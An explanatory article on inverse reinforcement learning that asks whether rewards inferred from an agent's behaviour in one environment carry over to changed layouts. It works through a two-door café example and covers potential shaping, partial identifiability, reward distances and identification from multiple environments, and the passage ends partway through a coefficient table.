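# Do inferred preferences carry over when the environment changes?

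## What is an inferred reward model, and what would show that it has carried over?

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. People do this constantly. For example, if a colleague walks past the nearest coffee machine to use another one, they presumably prefer the other machine's coffee. Since 2000, computer scientists have written programs that infer preferences, so that a robot can learn a job from demonstrations or a self-driving car can predict how the driver in the next lane will behave. Psychologists study the same skill in infants and adults.

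The observer, whether a person, an infant or a program, often watches the agent in one environment but needs to understand it in another. A road may close, someone may move the furniture, or a robot that learned from demonstrations in a simulator may start work on a real factory floor. The agent still wants the same thing, but different actions now lead to it. The question is whether the observer's model of the agent still holds.

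### States, actions and rewards

Most formal work on the question describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the standard definitions in full. The model has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for each action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and the agent acts to accumulate these rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

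A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value is the discounted total that the agent can expect from following it:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀ the reward on the current step, r₁ the reward on the next one, and E an average over whatever is random. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

A small example shows most of what can go right or wrong. An agent stands in a hall with two doors and chooses left or right. In layout 1, the left door leads to a café and the right door to a library, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. It gets a reward of 1 for each step in the café and 0 for each step in the library or the hall, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent goes left, it gets nothing on the first step, because it is still in the hall, and then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. If it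 goes right, its total is 0, so it goes left.

In layout 2 the doors are swapped, so left leads to the library and right to the café. Going right is now worth 9 and going left is worth nothing.

### Two names for one inference

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it. Russell had already stated the task in general terms, which Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, reproduce. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", together with the agent's sensory inputs if they matter and a model of the environment if one exists. From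 these the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. (The variety of circumstances is easy to read past. It turns out to matter a great deal.)

In the hall example, suppose the observer starts with three candidate rewards: the agent likes the café, likes the library, or doesn't care about either. For each candidate, the observer works out what a sensible agent would do in layout 1. A café lover goes left, a library lover goes right, and an indifferent agent goes left half the time. Seeing the agent go through the left door once rules out the library lover. The indifferent agent takes longer to rule out because it had an even chance of going left anyway, but after five trips to the left the evidence favours the café lover over the indifferent agent by 32 to 1.

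Real agents make mistakes, so many methods assume a soft-optimal policy, which favours better actions but gives every action some probability. Usually an action's probability is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and choosing well afterwards, and α sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. With α at 0.5, the café lover in layout 1 is about 90 (e^4.5) times as likely to go left as right. A single trip to the left no longer rules out the library lover, but the café lover is about 90 times as likely to make it.

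Psychologists call this skill theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, reviews the idea that it is inverse reinforcement learning. On this view, you predict what a friend will do by running a reinforcement learning model with the beliefs and desires you suppose she has, and you infer her beliefs and desires by running the model backwards from what she did. In Ruiz-Serra and Harré's account, the reward function stands for desires, and the transition function, as the agent understands it, stands for beliefs about how the world works. However, Jara-Ettinger points out that modellers have interpreted the reward function as a goal, as a desire and as an intention specific to one context, with little agreement about which is right.

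The agent's beliefs also matter in the hall. An agent that hasn't noticed the swap will go left in layout 2 and end up at the bookshelves, even though it still wants coffee. The predictions below therefore assume that the agent knows which layout it is in.

### The copier and the reward inferrer

Suppose two observers have both watched the agent go left in layout 1 many times. The first uses policy copying. It predicts that the agent will repeat its earlier actions, and it doesn't infer why the agent took them. (Behavioural cloning, a standard machine learning method of this sort, fits a policy directly to recorded demonstrations.) The second observer has inferred that the agent gets a reward of 1 at the café and 0 at the library.

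| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left door leads to | café | library |
| Right door leads to | library | café |
| Copier predicts | left | left |
| Reward inferrer predicts | left | right |
| Agent goes | left | right |

The second observer does not predict "right" from the reward alone. It has to combine the old reward with the new transition function and solve the problem again. Left is now worth 0 and right is worth 9, so it predicts that the agent will go right. The prediction depends on knowing how the new environment works as well as on the inferred reward. If the observer has the new layout wrong, its prediction can still be wrong even with a perfect reward.

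This intuition is behind Ng and Russell's preference for describing a task by a reward function rather than a policy. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*), and papers on the subject still repeat this claim a quarter of a century later.

The doors example illustrates the argument for calling a reward function "transferable". Arora and Doshi, who credit the argument to Russell, add that even a different level of noise in the transition function, a less drastic change than a swap, can make a learned policy unusable because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The same change does not affect the reward function.

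The claim that a reward is "succinct" is also easy to check. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 mazes with 49 states each, in which the agent earns reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Three numbers are enough to describe what the agent wants in all of the mazes, while a policy needs an entry for each state in each maze, or 4,900 entries in total.

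But the claim is about the agent's actual reward, and the observer only has an inferred one. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour in one environment and then lead to different behaviour in the next. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from this problem. A program that learns a reward may therefore not beat one that copies behaviour, and Villin and colleagues themselves say only that a reward can transfer "in principle". In one of their tests, each program learned from 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 unfamiliar environments. Learning a reward from a single environment did slightly worse than cloning the behaviour, with a worst-case loss of about 0.18 against 0.15.

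### What a layout change alters

A layout change is a change in walls, paths, starting point or object positions that alters where actions lead but not the reward function. Villin and colleagues define their environments this way, with one shared reward and differences only in the transition function and the distribution of starting states. Lazzati and Metelli also allow changes in the discount factor, and their agent can face a budget that it didn't face before. In the hall, the discount factor stays at 0.9 throughout.

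There is a catch in "leaves the reward function as it was", and it comes from how the observer lists the states.

If the states are hall, café and library, the swap changes the transition function, since "left" used to lead to the café and now leads to the library. The reward function is still 1 for the café and 0 for the library, so this is a layout change as defined. But if the observer defines the states by position, as hall, left room and right room, then going left leads to the left room in both layouts and the transition function doesn't change. Instead, the reward changes, from 1 in the left room to 1 in the right room, although nobody would say that the agent's tastes had changed. An observer who learned that the left room has reward 1 will send the agent to the library in layout 2. This is the same mistake the copier makes, even though this observer correctly inferred a reward.

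So a reward written over grid positions can't survive moved objects, and the remedy is to write it over the objects. The usual device is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Each feature φ is a measurable fact about the state s and the action a, and each weight w is how much the agent cares about that fact. In the hall, φ₁ is 1 when the agent is in the café, and φ₂ is 1 when it is in the library. Their weights are 1 and 0, respectively. In layout 2, the observer uses the same weights but measures the features again by checking where the café is now.

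A reward tied to positions can still transfer when only the walls move. In the mazes of Villin and colleagues, the walls vary at random from maze to maze, but the reward stays attached to the same goal states. Their learned reward has a separate number for every combination of state and action and does not represent objects, yet it can transfer because the goals stay where they are. It would be useless if the goals were shuffled. Tests that move walls and tests that move objects therefore measure somewhat different abilities, and a program can handle moved walls without being able to handle moved objects.

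Writing the reward over objects may not be enough either. Jara-Ettinger argues that a function from states to numbers does not show where the rewards come from, and so gives no method for predicting what will be rewarding somewhere new. In his examples, a person may go to a café for the coffee or for the friends who will be there. She may want coffee only after eating, or mostly in the mornings, and she may skip the better café because it is farther away and she has a meeting soon. If the agent in the hall was going left to see a friend, and in layout 2 the friend is in the library, then "café 1, library 0" gives the wrong prediction and the agent still goes left. The agent's reward function hasn't changed, but it depended on the friend rather than the café. The observer has to find the features that the agent actually cares about, and several sets of features will usually fit what the observer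 has seen so far.

### Three kinds of evidence

Three kinds of result would be evidence that the observer's reward model has carried over from layout 1 to layout 2, and any one can occur without the others. The first is a correct prediction in a layout where copying and reward inference give different predictions. The second is inferring the same reward afresh from behaviour in the new layout. The third is low loss, measured by the agent's true reward, when somebody optimises the inferred reward there.

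#### Correct prediction where copying fails

The swapped doors are such a test. The copier predicts left and the reward inferrer predicts right, so the observer's prediction shows which of the two it resembles. One correct prediction is weak evidence, since random guessing would be right half the time, but guessing would get ten in a row right only once in 1,024 tries on average. Experiments with infants use the same design, with two toys that swap places.

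In layout 3, by contrast, the hall is a different color and a bench is in a new place, but the left door still leads to the café. The copier and the reward inferrer both correctly predict that the agent will go left. The copier has no reward model but is as likely to succeed here as the reward inferrer, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of correct predictions changes the odds that an observer is a reward inferrer rather than a copier. Success in this layout is therefore no evidence that a reward model has carried over, however different the layout looks.

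The same thing happens with real algorithms. Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten environments that were equivalent, meaning that a reward learned in any one of them transfers perfectly to the others. In these environments, programs that imitated the behaviour did about as well as programs that learned a reward. A researcher who tested only on those environments could have reported excellent transfer for either approach.

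Layouts like the repainted hall are still useful as a control, because failing them is informative even though passing them isn't. An observer might follow the rule "if anything looks different, expect the other door", which gives the right prediction after the swap for the wrong reason. That observer would fail in the repainted hall.

An observer could also pass the swap test by learning the habit "this agent heads for the café", tied to the café instead of the door, without representing how much anything is worth. A second agent, which gets a reward of 0.7 per step in the library and 1 in the café, can separate this habit from a full reward model. With both rooms one step away, the library is worth 6.3 to this agent and the café 9, so it goes to the café. If the library stays where it is and the café is moved four steps away, the café is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, and the agent still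 goes there. At five steps the café is worth about 5.9, so the agent should go to the library. An observer who had learned both rewards would predict this switch, while one who had learned only the habit would predict the café at every distance. Whether a layout counts as a test therefore depends on which simpler explanation the experimenter wants to rule out, and it must at least rule out the copier.

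#### The same reward, inferred afresh

In this test, the observer sets aside what it learned in layout 1 and infers a reward from watching the agent in layout 2. If it again concludes that the agent prefers the café, its way of describing preferences doesn't depend on the layout. The observer that describes preferences by position fails the test, because it infers "left room" from layout 1 and "right room" from layout 2.

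Adding 5 to the reward of every state changes no choice in the hall, so "café 1, library 0, hall 0" and "café 6, library 5, hall 5" represent the same preferences. Villin and colleagues therefore shift a learned reward by whatever constant brings it closest to the true one before they report the distance between the two. Multiplying every reward by 2 doesn't change how a strictly optimal agent behaves, but it does change the behavior of a soft-optimal agent with a fixed α, whose odds of choosing the café rise from 90:1 to about 8,100:1.

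Agreement between two inferences can also be uninformative, because an observer who says "café" whatever the agent does will agree with itself in every layout. Agreement counts as evidence only if the same observer can answer "library" when it watches an agent go to the library. Even then, it shows only that the observer could have used its old model in the new layout, not that it would have.

#### Low loss by the true reward

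The last kind of evidence suits an observer who has to act for the agent rather than just predict what it will do. An evaluator finds the policy that is best under the inferred reward in the new layout, then scores that policy by what the agent really wants. The loss is the difference between this score and the highest achievable score.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definition. Write r for the agent's true reward, r̂ for the inferred one, P for a transition function, and V(π; r, P) for the value of policy π by reward r under P. Let π̂ be the policy that is optimal for r̂ under P. The inferred reward is ε-transferable (epsilon-transferable) to a set of transition functions if, for every P in the set,

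max over π of V(π; r, P) − V(π̂; r, P) ≤ ε

If this holds with ε = 0, the reward is exactly transferable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow ε to be above zero because an observer with finitely many demonstrations can't realistically expect to reach zero. The same ε has to cover the whole set of environments, so one bad environment is enough to raise it. Villin and colleagues use the same quantity in worst-case form, trying to make the largest loss over the available environments small.

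In the hall, the inferred reward "café 1, library 0" gives a loss of 0 in both layouts, so it is exactly transferable to the pair. Another observer might infer that the agent simply enjoys going left. This is a legitimate reward function that explains everything that happened in layout 1, and optimising it there also gives a loss of 0. In layout 2, however, optimising it sends the agent to the library for good, at a loss of 9. An inferred reward can therefore be just a copy of the policy written as a reward function, and such a reward fails the definition as long as the set contains layout 2.

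The choice of environments matters just as much for better guesses. Suppose the observer inferred the café's reward correctly but assigned the library a reward of 0.7 when its true reward is 0. The loss is 0 in both layouts 1 and 2. But in a layout where the library is one step away and the café is five, the best policy under the inferred reward goes to the library. It earns a true reward of 0, when it could have earned 5.9. The same reward model can therefore transfer to some environments and not others, so a claim that it is "transferable" is hard to evaluate unless it specifies the environments.

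Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state their definition for soft-optimal agents, so the value it uses includes a bonus for keeping choices random. In the hall, this bonus changes the numbers only a little. With α at 0.5, using the agent's layout 1 policy in layout 2 gives a loss of 8.8 instead of 9. Walking to the café every time also has a small loss, about 0.02, because it forgoes the bonus. Lazzati and Metelli use the same subtraction without the bonus.

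Counting how often the observer's policy matches the agent's would be simpler, but it can mislead. Arora and Doshi point out that two policies may differ in only one state, and that state may be the one that determines the outcome. In layout 2, for example, the copier's policy is faultless in two of the three states, because the agent has nothing left to choose once it is inside a room, but it loses all 9 points in the third state.

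Computing the loss requires knowing the true reward, a drawback that Arora and Doshi also note. Experimenters know it in a simulation because they wrote the reward function, but with people this requirement usually rules the measure out, and researchers have to rely on predictions and repeated inferences instead.

An inferred reward model can also predict choices badly yet lead to little loss. If the café gives a reward of 1 and the library gives 0.99, an observer who swaps the two values will predict the wrong door every time in both layouts, but an agent acting on the swapped values loses only 0.01 in reward.

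## Why can one environment leave the reward open?

The café reward and the left-door reward, under which the agent just enjoys going left, both explain everything the agent does in layout 1. Watching more trips won't show which reward is right, because a simple operation turns the café reward into the left-door reward without changing what a sensible agent does in layout 1. Such operations show how much of a reward function a single environment leaves open.

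The ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an observer who has unlimited data from a soft-optimal agent and the right model of how it chooses. For this observer, every reward that fits the data ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. The ambiguity can cause problems when the observer uses the reward in a different environment.

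### Moving reward along a path

Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later along paths in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. It starts from a potential, which is any function Φ that gives a number to each state. The reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a then changes from r to r′:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus of γΦ(s′) for entering a state and loses Φ(s′) at the next step. Discounting makes the loss equal to the earlier bonus. Over a whole path, these bonuses and losses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies does not change.

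In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this form for engineers who want to add hints to a reward, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. They traced some well-known bugs in such hints to bonuses that don't have this form. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy look best. The invariance is convenient for engineers, but it also means that a whole family of rewards fits the behaviour an observer sees.

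In the hall, let the potential be 10 in the café, which is what staying there forever is worth, and 0 elsewhere.

| Step in layout 1 | Café reward | Shaping term | Reshaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall, left, into the café | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Hall, right, into the library | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another step in the café | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Another step in the library | 0 | 0 | 0 |

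The reshaped reward is the left-door reward, which gives 9 for going left in the hall and 0 for everything else. Going left is still worth 9 and going right nothing, but the agent now gets all 9 at the door.

In layout 2, the left-door reward still favours the left door, so it gives the wrong prediction.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Ng and colleagues, which holds in every environment, because the guarantee applies to a bonus for entering the café by whichever door leads there. In layout 2, that bonus would move to the right door and the prediction would be correct. The observer went wrong by attaching the bonus to the action "left". But in layout 1, going left and entering the café are the same event, so the observer can't tell from the data which of them earned the 9.

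Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this failure. Suppose that action a in state s always leads to the state T(s, a), and that the observer records rewards by state and action. A reshaped reward is then

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The old transition function T is now part of the reward. If the new environment has a different transition function T′, the reward is off by γΦ(T(s, a)) − γΦ(T′(s, a)). In layout 2, this makes left look 9 too good and right 9 too bad, so a true advantage of 9 for the right door becomes an apparent advantage of 9 for the left. Other potentials can cause the same kind of error. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that in a deterministic environment, the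 observer can write every possible shaping as a reward on states and actions, because the state and action determine the next state.

Real agents make mistakes, but in layout 1 those mistakes don't help distinguish the two rewards. A soft-optimal agent's odds of choosing each door depend on the difference in value between the doors. That difference is 9 under both rewards, so the odds are the same under both.

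(Adding a constant to every reward is also potential shaping. A potential of −50 in every state adds 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 to every reward.)

### Moving reward among the outcomes of an action

When an action has several possible outcomes, next-state redistribution can also change the reward without changing behaviour. It shifts reward among those outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

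Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a square grid that wraps around at the edges, so that an agent leaving at the top comes back at the bottom. The observer watches the agent when the floor is slippery. If the agent tries to go right, it lands to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. In the new environment, the agent goes exactly where it intends. The following two rewards, which depend only on where the agent lands relative to where it was, produce the effect:

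| Agent lands | Reward A | Reward B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| right | 1 | −1 |
| up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| left | −1 | 1 |
| up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, going right earns an average of 1 under both A and B, since B gives (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Going left earns −1 under both, and going up or down earns 0, so no behaviour on that floor can distinguish A from B. But once the agent moves without slipping, A rewards going right and B rewards going left.

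Now suppose the floor is less slippery, and the agent slips diagonally only 1% of the time. B still gives −1 for landing straight to the right, but it now has to give 199 for slipping up-right or down-right to make the expected reward 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. So a tiny difference between the environments is enough to reverse the preference, but only with a strange reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this result for actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. Whatever expected rewards are assigned to all of these actions in the new environment, some reward function produces exactly those values and still fits everything the observer saw in the old environment. For each action, the proof needs only two linear equations, one that keeps the average reward under the old probabilities unchanged and one that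 sets the average under the new ones. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent.

The same operation works in the hall, although nothing there is random. An outcome with probability 0 doesn't affect the average, so its reward can be anything. In layout 1, the left door never leads to the library, so an observer could believe that entering the library through the left door earns 100, and no observation would contradict this. In layout 2, the left door does lead to the library, so this observer would calculate 100 for the left door and 9 for the right.

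The hall has three states and two actions (assuming left and right are also available inside the rooms, where neither does anything), so there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 conceivable transitions, each with its own reward. Redistribution leaves 12 dimensions of this reward free, and the potential leaves another 3. The observer learns only the remaining 3, which correspond to the odds of left against right in each state. If the agent is strictly optimal, the observer learns which action is better but not the odds.

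### Rewards that the behaviour never tests

A reward can also stay open simply because the agent can't reach the state it applies to. If a garden in layout 1 is behind a locked door, the agent will behave the same way whether the garden is worth 0 or 1,000 per step. If somebody then unlocks the door, the observer's prediction depends entirely on what it assumed about gardens. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states in the old and new environments are very different, and that the learned reward will then mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

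The problem is milder for states that the agent could reach but doesn't. A strictly optimal agent in layout 1 never enters the library, which shows that the library isn't better than the café. If the café gives 1 per step, the library's reward could still be any number below 1. A guess of 0.7 therefore fits the agent's behavior in layout 1, but it led to a loss of 5.9 when the café was five steps away. A soft-optimal agent's behavior is more informative, because how often it enters the library depends on how much worse the library is.

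Finally, the reward could be the same at every step. If every step earns 5, every policy earns 50, so every policy is optimal, including always going left. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict behaviour in layout 2.

Whether the observer can rule out indifference depends on how it assumes the agent breaks ties. An indifferent agent that chooses at random would soon go right, but one that may break ties in any way could go left forever. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues therefore assume that an optimal agent takes each of its best actions some of the time. Skalse and Abate show that without this assumption, behaviour doesn't always settle which policies are best, even in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

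### How different can the surviving rewards be?

Measuring the damage requires a distance between reward functions. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't give a useful distance, because the result doesn't reflect how the functions rank policies. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the ranking. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions with almost the same numbers but opposite rankings.

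Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoid this (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison). The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that one can reach from the given reward by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, take the smallest, measured by the square root of the sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
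3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in exactly the opposite order. A constant reward is at distance 0.5 from every reward that ranks some policies above others. This distance is called a pseudometric because two different functions can be at distance 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) justifies using a pseudometric because rewards with different numbers may be equivalent.

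The STARC distance also bounds the loss from using the wrong reward. If one policy scores higher than another under the inferred reward, switching to it can lose some true value, but the loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, at least one such switch loses a lot.

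Both redistribution and the ranking of policies depend on where actions lead, so the distance between two rewards can change with the environment. For example, the distance between the café reward and the left-door reward is 0 in layout 1 and 1 in layout 2.

Skalse and Abate prove that something similar happens almost everywhere. Their theorems apply to any observer whose data can't distinguish rewards that differ by the operations above, including observers of optimal agents and of both standard types of soft-optimal agent.

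By Theorem 52, if the new transition function differs from the old one, some rewards that fit the same behaviour have different best policies in the new environment. By Theorem 53, whatever behaviour the observer saw, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds even if the two transition functions differ in only one state and by an arbitrarily small amount.

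Theorems 54 and 55 establish the same two results for a changed discount factor, as when an observer learns a reward from a patient person and gives it to a less patient robot. They require only that the agent's choice affects what happens next in at least one state.

Here the culprit is potential shaping, whose payments cancel only at the discount factor for which they were calculated. Skalse and Abate's example is an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop at one place on the way. Put a potential of 10 on the stop, and use a discount factor of 0.9. This adds 9 to the first step of the detour and takes 10 from the second:

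At discount 0.9: 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0

At discount 0.8: 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1

The change is invisible at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.8 it makes the detour look better by 1. If the direct route is truly better by 0.5, the observer will choose the wrong route. A potential of 1,000 would make the detour look better by 100, and a potential of −1,000 would make it look worse by 100. Some choice of potential can therefore produce either preference at the new discount factor, however strong the agent's true preference is.

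### Distances meant for every environment

Earlier reward distances dealt with the environment differently. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted to compare rewards without training a policy, partly because a test in one environment shows little about the next. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), uses no information about where actions lead. It first removes the effect of shaping by converting each reward r to

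C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions, whether or not the environment allows the resulting transitions. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and defines the distance between them as √((1 − ρ)/2).

With all states and actions equally likely, the EPIC distance between the café reward and the left-door reward is about 0.8, even though no behaviour in layout 1 can distinguish them. If the bonus of 9 is given for entering the café by either door, and the shaping formula sets the rewards for all other transitions, the distance is 0. So EPIC detects the mistake that matters in layout 2.

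Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss of an optimal policy even under different dynamics. This is consistent with Theorem 53 because their guarantee requires a small EPIC distance to the true reward, and behaviour in one environment can't ensure that the observer's inferred reward is that close.

Because EPIC ignores the dynamics, it needs reward values for transitions that may never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is often inaccurate on transitions outside its training data. It instead proposes DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which assumes that the transition function is known and draws next states from it. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues reply that impossible transitions can still affect DARD, and that DARD has no bound on the loss. They also criticise EPIC's bound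 because it scales with the size of the reward values rather than with how much the agent stands to gain or lose.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. The improvement is moderate, and STARC distances are still hard to estimate accurately in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a reshaped copy of it was about 0.9 when it should have been 0, on a scale where exact opposites are at 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order.

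To measure transfer, the STARC distance has to use the new environment's transition function. It is then a good way to score an inferred reward when the true reward is known, but it doesn't help the observer choose among rewards that all fit the data.

### What a prior or a narrower class of rewards can repair

The transfer theorems concern the worst rewards consistent with the data. They allow a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, and they assume no prior belief about which rewards are more plausible. They also assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses, so neither more observation in the same environment nor a better model of the agent's mistakes would remove the problem.

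If two surviving rewards are at distance 1, at least one of them must be 0.5 or more from the true reward, so the observer can't rule out a bad answer. But the theorems don't show that an ordinary algorithm will return one. Villin and colleagues found only a slight disadvantage to learning a reward from a single environment, which is far from a systematic reversal of preferences.

A prior can help a lot with the stranger cases. When the agent slips 1% of the time, reward B has to give 199 for an accidental diagonal step and −1 for the intended step. Few people would find this as plausible as a reward of 1 for going right. More generally, a small change in dynamics can have a large effect only if some rewards are large, so limiting the size of rewards gives some protection against small changes.

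The hall is harder because both rewards are ordinary. They predict the same probabilities at every step in layout 1, so no observation there changes the odds between them. If the observer starts out thinking the café reward is three times as likely as the left-door reward, it will still think so after a million trips. Its prediction for layout 2 therefore depends on its prior over the two rewards.

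Reasonable priors can favour different rewards. Suppose the observer writes rewards in a table of states and actions. The café reward needs two entries of 1, for left and right inside the café, while the left-door reward needs a single entry of 9. A prior for fewer non-zero entries favours the left-door reward, and a prior for smaller numbers favours the café reward. The observer therefore can't choose the simplest explanation without first specifying what counts as simple.

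Skalse and Abate describe what a prior would need to do. Suppose the true reward belongs to a set of likely rewards with 95% probability, the algorithm always chooses from this set when it can, and, within the set, behaviour in the old environment determines what matters in the new one. The inferred reward will then be good enough with at least 95% probability. The last condition is the main difficulty, and a set that contains both the café reward and the left-door reward doesn't meet it.

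The observer can instead exclude some rewards altogether. If rewards may depend only on the state and action, the observer cannot redistribute reward among next states, and Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply. This restriction excludes rewards A and B on the slippery grid, because both depend on where the agent lands. But it still allows potential shaping, because the observer can choose any potential and average it over the next states. The left-door reward already depends only on a state and an action, so the two-door problem is unchanged.

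Narrower classes of reward remove more candidates. If the reward is for one transition only, no two candidates differ by potential shaping, so Theorems 54 and 55 no longer apply. If the reward may depend only on the state, the observer can't express the left-door reward.

These repairs work only if the true reward belongs to the class. Suppose the agent likes the café as before, but the right-hand door is heavy and pushing it reduces the agent's reward by 12. In layout 1, the agent goes left. In layout 2, going right is worth 9 − 12 = −3 and going left is worth 0, so it goes left again and ends up in the library. An observer restricted to rewards on states cannot represent a heavy door. It would attribute the agent's reluctance to go right in layout 1 to a dislike of the library, and would confidently predict that the agent goes right in layout 2.

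## How many environments, and which, settle the reward?

The agent goes right in layout 2, which rules out the left-door reward. But a second layout doesn't always determine the whole reward, and some parts can't be determined however many layouts the observer sees. For soft-optimal agents, the observer can use linear algebra to work out exactly what a given set of layouts can determine about the reward.

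### One free number per state

A soft-optimal agent takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp(α[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, including the bonus for keeping choices random. Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Substituting this and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

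The observer can estimate π by counting choices. Even if it also knows α, γ and where actions lead, it still doesn't know V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V could be any function. Each V gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward behaves as the observer saw.

So a single policy leaves one free number per state. Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward on states and actions has nk entries. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and n entries remain. In the hall, that is 6 − 3 = 3. (These are the same three dimensions that potential shaping left open, since changing V in the formula is potential shaping.)

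### What the second layout adds

Let D be the agent's reward for going left in the hall minus its reward for going right. Let K be the café's reward per step minus the library's. Since the agent stays in the room it enters, the café is worth 9K more than the library from the hall. With α at 0.5, odds of 90 to 1 mean that one door is worth 9 more than the other, so the observer has two equations:

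Layout 1: D + 9K = 9

Layout 2: D − 9K = −9

Layout 1 alone allows the café reward (D = 0, K = 1), the left-door reward (D = 9, K = 0) and any mixture of them. The two equations together allow only D = 0 and K = 1.

The general method is the same. Each environment gives its own formula for the reward, with its own unknown V, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γE₂[V₂(s′)] = (1/α)[log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)]

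The observer knows everything on the right. The left has 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) derive a simple test from this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. Cao and colleagues had already proved that two sufficiently different environments are enough, but their condition was hard to check in practice.

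For layouts 1 and 2 the coefficients are as follows, leaving out the minus sign on the second half, which doesn't affect the rank:

| | V₁ hall | V₁ café | V₁ library | V₂ hall | V₂ café | V₂ library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall, left | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Hall, right | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Café, either action | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
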